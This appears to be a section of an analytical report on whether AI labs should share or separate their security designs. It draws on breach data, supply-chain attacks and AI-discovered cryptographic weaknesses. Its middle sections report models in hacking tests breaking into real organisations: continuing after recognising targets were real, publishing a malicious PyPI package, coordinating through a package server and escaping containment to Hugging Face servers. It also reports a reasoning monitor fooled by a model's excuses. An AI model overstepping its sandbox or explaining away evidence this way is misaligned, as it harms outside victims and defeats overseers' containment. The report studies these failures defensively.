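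These headline figures count flaws that had no fix together with flaws that the maker had fixed months earlier but the owner never patched, so they don't establish that the workshop was wrong or that technology attacks are now the main danger. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the recent rise more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI. Experts who maintain one common system can correct slow patching, which also let Slammer infect databases, while different designs give real protection against flaws with no fix.

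Misconfiguration does not appear among these causes, partly because of how the analysts count. In its 2025 edition, Verizon calculated the equivalent shares only for breaches whose first step was known, and left out those caused by staff errors or insiders. A bad setting can also be counted under another cause. If an administrator forgets to require a second proof of identity and a thief logs in with a stolen password, the breach is recorded as stolen credentials. The workshop's belief about configuration therefore remains unproven, though Mandiant says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from "human and systemic failures".

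Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and people contributed to 62%, for example by making mistakes or being deceived. These shares overlap with each other and with the first steps in the table, since one breach can involve a supplier's software, a flaw in it and a careless employee. A lab's own security design does little about a weak supplier, whether or not other labs share that design.

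The order is different for intrusions into cloud systems, which labs depend on heavily. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) ranks deception by phone first, at 23%. A caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password exploits a procedure. The same story might work at every lab with identical procedures, but the caller still has to deceive someone at each one.

For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose exploited flaws account for a third of each lab's risk, and a common design makes all of that third shared. If each of five labs has a 9.75% chance of a breach in a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one breach is then about 32%, and the chance that all five are breached is about 3%. If the labs shared none of their risk, these chances would be 40% and almost zero. But the shared part could easily be larger than a third, because a common login system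 can also expose every lab to a stolen credential, as Storm-0558 demonstrated.

### What nobody records

Famous failures are a biased sample of shared systems. When one stolen key opened mailboxes at 22 organisations, governments investigated and newspapers reported it. Break-ins at 22 separate email servers would have produced 22 small stories, or none. Nobody keeps a comparable count of the attacks that a shared defence stopped. CrowdStrike's software presumably blocked intrusions on many of the computers it later crashed, but there is no public total to set against the $5.4 billion. A fair test would compare breach rates at similar organisations with shared and separate defences, adjusting for how much each group attracts attackers. The three failures don't provide that comparison, so we can learn from them how shared systems fail but can't estimate how often.

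Espionage creates the opposite bias, because quiet data theft may never appear in any record, while an outage or a ransom demand is hard to miss. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained technology jobs under false identities. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody detected.

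This also affects the shares in the table. An intruder who logs in with a valid password looks like an ordinary employee, whereas a clumsy exploit may crash a program and set off an alarm, so stolen credentials and insiders may account for more of the undetected thefts than of the detected ones. But the best exploits also leave few traces, so the true share of zero-days could be higher too. Neither report can show which effect is larger, and a lab worried about state attackers has to plan for both kinds of attack.

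The data are also slightly out of date. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* reports that Verizon gathered them before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws.

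## What AI labs already share, and the 2026 testing incidents

Frontier labs have separate staff, buildings and keys, but they buy from many of the same suppliers. In the breach formulas, such shared parts account for almost all of the chance of losing every lab at once. Disclosures from labs and suppliers give a partial picture of how many parts are shared. They also describe a real shared failure in 2026, when a mistake at one testing company let models from four labs break into outside organisations.

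### How separate the labs' defences are

| Part | What several labs have in common | Known differences |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia's processors | Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself; Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips |
| Cloud hosts | Amazon and Microsoft supply both OpenAI and Anthropic | Google and Meta rely mostly on their own data centres |
| Operating and container software | Linux, and tools such as Kubernetes that manage programs across many machines | Each lab's own settings and additions |
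| Code libraries | Open-source packages, many of them in Python | Which versions a lab installs, and how soon |
| Data contractors | Firms that recruit experts to write and grade training examples | How much of this work a lab does itself |
| Outside evaluators | Irregular, METR and government institutes | Each lab's in-house tests |

The labs differ most clearly in their chips. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, which need their own software, so a flaw in Nvidia's software does not affect that training. But Anthropic also rents TPUs, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A halt at TSMC's factories would delay every lab's growth, but it would not stop the chips already running or expose any lab's model weights.

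Two labs on the same cloud share the software that keeps customers apart and the people who administer it, but they don't usually share machines, and each holds its own keys. Anthropic's use of several clouds and kinds of chip protects it against an outage at any one supplier. But it also increases the risk of theft, as in the Linux records, because each extra provider is another place to steal from.

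All labs also depend on the same few standard encryption methods. Little is public about their login systems, which the Storm-0558 theft showed to be among the most dangerous parts to share. An outsider therefore can't calculate what fraction of the labs' risk is shared, and the labs probably can't either, since each knows only its own suppliers.

Evaluators are easier to trace because labs name them. METR has investigated incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the US Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Sharing evaluators is sensitive because they work with unreleased models, often with the safeguards switched off.

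### Flaws in shared software

The flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, is a good test of how much the differences in the table help. Cloud companies use containers to keep programs apart on one machine. The security company Wiz found that an attacker could build a container that escaped and took control of the whole machine, including other customers' programs. Nvidia released a fix in July 2025. Wiz had found another way out of the same toolkit less than a year before, so the earlier fix had not kept the component safe for long.

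Nobody has shown that a lab lost anything through this flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could have been exposed wherever they used Nvidia chips in machines that also ran an outsider's containers. An outsider has much less chance of planting a malicious container on machines that a lab reserves for itself. Training on TPUs does not use the toolkit, so this difference in design would have protected much of Google's own work from the flaw.

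Attackers can also plant a flaw in shared software. In March 2026, somebody published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same format. The added code collected passwords and keys from computers that installed it. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its own code. Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to several labs, said the attack had affected it. Labs that installed the poisoned versions could also have lost keys, but only Mercor was shown to be affected. A breach at a contractor could still expose labs' training methods, because a contractor that works for several labs may know what each is trying to teach its models.

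Two months later, a similar attack did reach a lab. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reports that attackers compromised TanStack, another widely used open-source library, on 11 May 2026. OpenAI found two affected employee devices on its corporate network, but no evidence that the attackers had taken customer data or intellectual property or compromised production systems. As a precaution, it changed the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine and gave users a deadline for updating the applications.

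OpenAI's loss was small partly because of where the code landed. Labs that follow RAND's SL2 rule keep their weights on servers, so a thief who controls an employee's laptop still has to reach the weights. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would also protect a lab from many poisoned libraries, since other users often discover them quickly. This delay has the same drawback as staggered updates.

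### One testing company and four labs

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests how well unreleased models can hack. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Labs switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from hacking, to measure its full ability. The barrier between the simulated network and the internet is then the main protection for people outside the test. In some of Irregular's tests during 2026, that barrier was missing, and neither Irregular nor the labs noticed for months.

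| Lab | When it happened | What its models broke into | When the lab confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One incident in January, three from April onwards | Several organisations, in four incidents | 30 July, and September for the January incident |
| OpenAI | No date given | One website | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | One company | 5 August |
| Google | May | Three companies | 18 September |

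*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's incidents arose from the same security issues that had led to the incidents at other labs, as a spokesperson for Irregular, which was running the test, confirmed. Google's Gemini model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

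Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest description of the break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name on the internet. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It did this in four runs, and in each it recognised at some point that the system was real but carried on.

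Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

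The models used weak passwords, unprotected pages and other well-known weaknesses, none of which took advanced hacking to exploit. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so a reachable system looked like part of the exercise. In July, the company accepted the models' statements that they believed this. In September, after studying the transcripts further, it withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real.

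OpenAI's incident closely resembles the one with Opus 4.7. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model attacked a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several customers attacked the same domain. Irregular normally checks that an invented name is unused, but its check missed this little-known domain. The labs' incidents therefore had the same victim as well as the same cause. Four evaluators inventing their own company names would have been very unlikely to send several labs' models to the same website.

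### Whose job it was to cut the connection

In their main accounts, none of the companies says who was supposed to make sure the test machines were offline. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither of them knew about it until late July. Irregular also calls the access unintentional, but argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. One of Sabin's sources said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own expectations. Each may have assumed that the other had made sure the machines were offline.

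A lab could have discovered the problem by trying to load a web page from inside the test. Anthropic's list of measures that might have prevented the incidents includes checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes blocking internet access as one of the basic controls. Irregular had four well-funded labs as customers, and any of them could have checked for internet access, but it seems that none did in time.

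The two companies also disagree about how far the mistake extended. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario and says the later disclosures all concern the same underlying problem. But Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and all had a live connection. Only one of the three was a case of mistaken identity. Changing one company name would not have kept Mythos 5 off PyPI, so the live connection was the more important error, and it probably affected more than one test.

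Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Their rarity made them hard to notice, because a monitor has to pick out a real attack among thousands of permitted ones. But a lab that runs enough simulations is likely to have at least one incident. Suppose the rate was exactly one in 10,000 and a lab ran 20,000 simulations. The chance of at least one incident at that lab would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The chance that four such labs all had one would be about 56%. The models' choices varied from run to run, but the danger had a common cause, which was that the machines were online. If they had been offline, no lab would have had an incident.

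When several labs hire the same company to do their setup, its careless settings can therefore affect all of them. Irregular's staff were the kind of experts the Air Force's advisers wanted to build a common configuration, and their mistake affected the labs that used their work.

The barrier that failed was meant to contain models, so the incidents are poor evidence about defences against theft. Nobody stole a lab's weights through Irregular's tests. Anthropic runs these tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out. Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems. Outside organisations suffered the damage, and the two that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed it. Since the labs bore little of the harm, Nagaraj and Lee's model would predict that they spend too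 little on checking their suppliers.

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to write down each test's set-up with the customer and to recheck invented names before each run. According to a person who spoke to Semafor, it also cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Because every lab used the same supplier, each repair protected all of them at once and did not have to be repeated at four separate evaluators.

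### OpenAI's own test environment

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, happened the same summer but did not involve Irregular. OpenAI ran the test itself, in an environment it had designed to keep models offline. Its models got out through zero-days, which OpenAI (2026) first disclosed on 21 July.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each AI agent (a model working on its own with software tools) had an isolated virtual computer. It could install software only through Artifactory, JFrog's program for fetching and storing public packages. OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, which could reach the internet, so an agent that controlled Artifactory could reach the internet too.

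OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. Agents that were meant to work separately began to use Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May some had used a flaw in it to get onto the internet, and a team inside OpenAI noticed. On 26 June, agents exploited an unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

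Artifactory stopped working on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI then found the administrator-level break-in, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew of. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents found a new way out the following day. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories while looking for the answers to their test.

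Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own models, and on 20 July the two companies, investigating separately, found the same stolen credentials. As in the Storm-0558 theft, a victim noticed a problem that the company at its source had missed.

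OpenAI had several layers of protection, but too many of them depended on Artifactory. It supplied the software, provided the way out and hosted the message board. Many tests also used the same Artifactory password. OpenAI concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another.

The damage also came closer to the lab's core systems than anything in Irregular's tests. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take control of an underlying machine. In a separate run the same day, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on customer data or products, and the agents were seeking test answers, not model weights. But one of the lab's internal defences failed, and OpenAI afterwards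 tightened access to its weights.

A separate design did contain this failure in one respect, since only OpenAI's models were involved. But OpenAI's custom environment was built from common parts, and the agents attacked flaws in those parts. Any organisation that ran the same version of Artifactory in a similar way could have had the same flaws. OpenAI reported them to JFrog, whose other customers could then benefit from the fixes.

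### A third environment and a common pattern

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and some systems that they could not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the rest of the internet. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public warning. On 28 July, monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

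AISI identified 19 events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. Anthropic has separately acknowledged that AISI reported an incident with Claude Mythos 5. In one of the OpenAI events, the model used an access token that another lab's separately trained agent had left in public view on the open internet.

| | Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access intended | No, according to the labs | Package downloads only | Yes |
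| How models went beyond the test | An open connection | Zero-days in Artifactory | Misuse of permitted access |
| Whose models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | OpenAI | OpenAI and another lab |
| First known event | January | May | 25 July or soon after |
| When staff understood the problem | Late July | 20 July | 28 July |

Separate arrangements therefore did not prevent failure. The immediate faults differed, but the conditions around them were much alike. All three organisations switched off safeguards, told a model to attack something and relied on a boundary to contain the attack. The trouble often started when the intended task was too hard or impossible. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved problems made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Two of Anthropic's models likewise turned to the internet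 after failing to reach their fictional targets.

This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, since every team found it difficult to contain a persistent AI model whose task had no legitimate solution. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing had never covered a misleading exercise of this kind. If each lab had used its own evaluator, one open connection would have affected fewer labs, but the evaluators might still all have believed that a simulated target makes a test safe.

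Three well-publicised failures are a biased sample of test environments, but Anthropic's later search partly corrects for that bias. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including training and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incident as serious as the four already known. All four came from the same outside supplier, so for Anthropic at least, risk was concentrated there.

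### How one disclosure led to the next

OpenAI's report of 21 July, about an incident involving a zero-day, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, when the first suspicious transcripts appeared. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found six, in three incidents, where Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic also found a mistake, unrelated to the zero-day, at the testing company Irregular. It told Irregular and tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular alerted OpenAI to a second OpenAI incident on 29 July.

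This was possible because Anthropic had kept searchable records and the labs shared a supplier that could warn the others. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs by late July. With separate suppliers, other labs would have benefited from Anthropic's discovery only by reading about it and checking their own, differently designed environments for similar faults.

In its hurried first search, Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. That set contained the January incident. The company discovered the omission in August, while assembling material for METR's independent review. Anthropic then ran the wider search, first scanning for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

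The company also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the original three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A second AI system adds little protection if it accepts the first one's faulty reasoning. In this case, a different kind of monitor was a better safeguard than another copy of the same kind.

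Labs have begun to build tests from each other's failures. Anthropic built exercises that recreate parts of its own incidents and of the attack on Hugging Face. In a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the exercises are simulations, so a model that says it is in one is correct.

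Public disclosure was less even. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August and, according to Fortune (2026), promised a full retrospective. Google confirmed its own only on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal had the story, about seven weeks after Irregular had notified the labs. The delay probably did little harm to Irregular's other customers, who already knew. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) sets out, for others doing similar work, the changes AISI made before resuming most of its tests: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests and a review of how it designs them. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommended telling affected parties, the government and the public about such incidents, but the practices are voluntary. A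 lab with its own evaluator and its own design has no common supplier to pass on a private warning, so it depends more on what its competitors choose to publish.

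## How flaws found by AI change the comparison

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment found the flaws in Artifactory themselves, while looking for answers to a test. Separate designs hinder attackers mainly by requiring more skilled labour, and an attacker with a similar model needs much less of it to develop an exploit. But labs can use the same models to find their own flaws first.

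### How quickly models find and exploit flaws

Between them, models had solved 700 of the problems in ExploitGym, the test those agents were taking, or 78% of the total. A single model would succeed less often on a single try, but an attacker can rerun a model and needs only one working exploit.

The time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit has also fallen, from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That is about 700 times shorter, but the work needed to produce an exploit may have fallen by less. The interval leaves out the time spent finding the flaw, and it can shrink because people start sooner as well as because they finish faster. The essay also cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. This means they grow at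 least eightfold in a year, up from less than threefold.

The companies that build the models are worried enough to restrict them. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that a week earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The warning is a forecast, and some signatories sell the models and security products it would encourage people to buy.

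These figures don't measure exploit prices, so the tenfold fall in the next example is an assumption. If prices halved every four months, matching the pace in the UK estimate, they would fall tenfold in about 13 months.

### The cost example with cheaper exploits

In the earlier example, exploits for five separate designs cost between 5 and 40 units each, an exploit for the shared design cost 25, and each use against a lab cost 1 more. In the next table, every exploit costs a tenth as much, and each use still costs 1.

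| Labs the attacker wants | Cost with separate designs | Cost with the shared design |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Two | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Three | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Four | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Five | 14.5 | 7.5 |

The extra cost of attacking all five labs when their designs are separate rather than shared falls from 70 units to 7. The extra cost of attacking a single lab when the design is shared rather than separate falls from 20 to 2. Both fall tenfold because the attacker's cost per target is the same under either arrangement. The total costs still cross at three labs. Cheaper exploits therefore don't favour either arrangement in this example, but they make the choice between them matter less.

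They also weaken deterrence. Suppose again that each breached lab is worth 10 units to the attacker. With separate designs, three of the five labs were unprofitable to attack at the old costs. At the new costs, even the best-defended lab takes only 5 units to breach, so all five are profitable targets. The shared design also stops deterring a thief who wants just one model worth 10 units, because breaching it now costs 3.5 units instead of 26.

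As exploits get cheaper, the work an attacker has to do at each target makes up a larger share of the cost of breaching all five labs. That share rises from 5% to 34% with separate designs, and from 17% to 67% with the shared design. If better defences raised that work from 1 unit to 5 at each lab, breaching all five would cost 20 units more under either arrangement. Once exploits are cheaper, using separate designs instead of the shared one adds only 7 units.

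The cost per target may fall too. OpenAI's agents both wrote exploits and carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. If AI also made carrying out a break-in ten times cheaper, every cost in the original example would fall tenfold, and each arrangement would keep its relative advantage.

### What still slows an attacker

An exploit is useless without a way to reach the flawed program. If only a few machines can connect to the server that holds the weights, an outsider must first take over one of them or recruit somebody who uses it. A model that writes exploits in hours does little to speed up recruiting an insider.

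Attackers can also practise on software like Linux or Artifactory by installing it on their own machines and letting a model attack it thousands of times without anybody noticing. They can't do this with software that a lab wrote for itself and never released, so they have to probe the live system, where each failed attempt may raise an alarm. This is an advantage of separate in-house designs, but it lasts only while the code stays secret. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly made the source code of its Claude Code application public.

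Restricting the best hacking models to trusted users also raises an attacker's costs, but an attacker who steals one from the weakest lab may be able to use it to breach the others. Suppose breaching the first lab costs the original 6 units, and the stolen model then makes the remaining exploits ten times cheaper. Breaching all five labs with separate designs then costs 19 units instead of 100. Breaching all five with the shared design still costs 30, because the attacker has to develop the only exploit needed before stealing anything. In that case, the shared design is harder to defeat no matter how many labs the attacker wants to breach. The effect would be smaller for a state that already had a comparable model, or for a thief without the computing power to run the stolen one.

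Detection works against AI attackers too, partly because they can be noisy, as OpenAI's agents were when they overloaded Artifactory. But staff have to act on the alarms, and if exploits take only hours, a lab has to give someone the authority to stop a suspicious process at once.

Physical limits are the hardest defenses for software to get around. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the lab's hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. Copying the weights out would take 23 days, whether the exploit took ten months or ten hours to write, and defenders could notice the transfer at any point. A completely isolated network, which RAND requires at SL5, forces a thief to get somebody or something inside. These limits do much less to protect training methods, which take up far less data than weights.

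### Auditing one design or five

When labs share a code base, a model has to find each flaw only once. Engineers check the finding, repair the code, and send the same fix to every lab. With five separate designs, each lab has to run its own search, investigate its own false alarms, and test its own repairs. AI makes the searches cheaper, but experts still have to decide which findings are real and whether a fix will break something else. If an AI search costs 1 unit and the expert work that follows costs 4, auditing one design costs 5 units and auditing five costs 25. Labs with a common design could spend the same 25 units auditing it five times with different models.

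In the cost example, exploits for all five separate designs originally cost 95 units to develop, so a common design had to cost more than 95 to break to give better protection against every kind of attacker. Once AI makes the separate exploits ten times cheaper, that threshold falls to 9.5. The common design then costs only 2.5 to break, but if audits removed enough flaws to raise that cost above 9.5, it would protect better than the separate designs even against an attacker who wanted all five labs. The labs could also audit their separate designs, which would raise the threshold again, so a common design gains only if auditing it together is more thorough than auditing five designs separately.

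AI audits can find many flaws and still miss the one that an attacker will use. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so five audits may all miss the same flaw. If the five labs share a design, that flaw exposes all of them.

Fixing a flaw can expose it, because an attacker who sees the fix can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. A leaked fix endangers at most one lab if each has its own design, but every lab that has not yet installed it if they share one. Labs that share code could all update at once, but then a bad update would affect all of them. If they updated in turn, attackers could study the fix while some labs waited, and even a day's wait is dangerous if an exploit takes 10 hours to develop. Keeping the code and the fixes private would ease this trade-off.

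There is more evidence about attack than about defence. An industry letter in August 2026 said AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The claim is plausible, but it doesn't show whether defenders are fixing flaws faster than attackers are finding them. The clearest examples of models finding shared weaknesses before attackers used them come from cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures.

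### Why almost everyone uses the same cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, and check that a message or software update came from its stated sender. Both computers have to use the same algorithm, so a lab that invented its own could not connect securely to anybody else.

A second reason for sharing is that nobody can prove these algorithms secure. The security engineer Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often show that breaking an algorithm would mean solving a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. People trust an algorithm after many experts have spent years trying and failing to break it. If each lab had its own, those experts would have to divide their attention, and most of the algorithms would get little scrutiny.

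The result is a deliberate monoculture. Internet connections that have not moved to newer standards rely mostly on two algorithms, P-256 and X25519, according to cryptography engineer Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). Both use elliptic curves, equations that make some calculations easy to do and very hard to undo. Geer accepted this sort of common core in 2004, on condition that it was the best-defended part of the system.

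A mathematical weakness in such an algorithm would affect every lab that used it, even if the labs had different security designs and different encryption software. For this kind of flaw, the Air Force workshop was right to call a successful standard a monoculture.

### The findings of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature algorithm that NIST was considering as a future standard. The other worked against a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and neither attack affected systems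 in use. The HAWK result is a good example of a shared audit because it warned everyone who might later have adopted the algorithm.

The findings announced in December concern cryptography that people rely on. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, citing discoveries by AI companies as one reason. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the two companies, each testing its own unreleased models, had independently discovered that some of the cryptography now in use online is weaker than experts had believed.

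The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies reported them to the government and are withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But both companies, which had planned to move to those standards in several years, now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for their critical systems. They would be unlikely to accept that expense and disruption if they thought the danger was remote.

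Neither company named the algorithms. Valsorda inferred that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA had told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Those lists leave out P-256 and X25519 but include a larger curve and RSA, an older algorithm. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred the larger curve and RSA in earlier guidance, so the lists might have looked the same without a new attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That advice covers far more systems than Valsorda's inference, and it may simply be cautious.

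The cost of an attack is also unknown. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes US agencies as saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda notes that this wording would fit an attack that works today but that few organisations can afford. That would reassure most companies, but not a lab whose most serious opponents are states. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement two days later confirmed weaknesses but did not say that anyone had used them to read a message or forge a signature.

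The companies also did not say whether they both found the same weaknesses, how much of the work their models did, or whether anyone else had found the weaknesses first. The second lab's success suggests that anyone with a comparable model could find such weaknesses. The companies pointed out that labs outside the United States are also doing this research.

An attacker who could forge signatures might pass off malicious software as a genuine update, or pose as a trusted server, at any lab that still accepted the weak algorithm. The effect would resemble the 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key, except that the attacker would not have to steal a key. In the breach formulas, this risk belongs entirely to the shared part.

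### Backups based on different mathematics

The remedy is another common standard. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the two labs, backed the move to NIST's algorithms. Agreeing on one replacement lets them test it together and keep communicating, but it also creates another monoculture. NIST's two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

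NIST limits this risk by also choosing algorithms based on different mathematics, so that one breakthrough is unlikely to defeat them all.

| Task | Main standard | Alternative | State of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a secret key | ML-KEM, based on structured lattices | HQC, based on error-correcting codes | Still in development in October 2026 |
| Signing messages and software | ML-DSA, based on structured lattices | SLH-DSA, based on hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint | Finished in August 2024 |

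NIST (2025) chose HQC as a fallback in case ML-KEM proved vulnerable. HQC needs more computing resources, so ML-KEM remains the recommended choice. NIST expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that ML-KEM is still the only finished standard for its task, and that NIST plans no other backup. For signatures, SLH-DSA already exists as an alternative to ML-DSA, but its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, and the NSA does not approve it for national security systems.

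A separate Anthropic result, published on 30 November, showed why the backup might matter. It described a quantum algorithm for attacking some structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, assessed the algorithm in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that using it against the actual standards would take vastly more work than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even running the algorithm for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of the standards.

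The result matters mainly because it implies that if designers made the lattices larger in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The attack exploits the regular structure that makes these algorithms efficient, and Anthropic reported no improved attack on lattices without that structure. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. The panel also recommended continuing the move to them, but strongly urged NIST to standardise more algorithms with diverse designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

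A backup algorithm helps only after people learn that the main one has failed. It can't protect messages that an opponent recorded earlier and can now decrypt, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The panel therefore also encouraged hybrids, which combine two algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break both. Every lab can use the same hybrid and still benefit from this layered diversity.

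The most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM with X25519. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, X25519 is already weak, and connections that use this hybrid depend almost entirely on ML-KEM. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would restore the second layer, but the HQC standard may not be ready for labs that finish their move in the first half of 2027.

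## Proposals for organising security across labs

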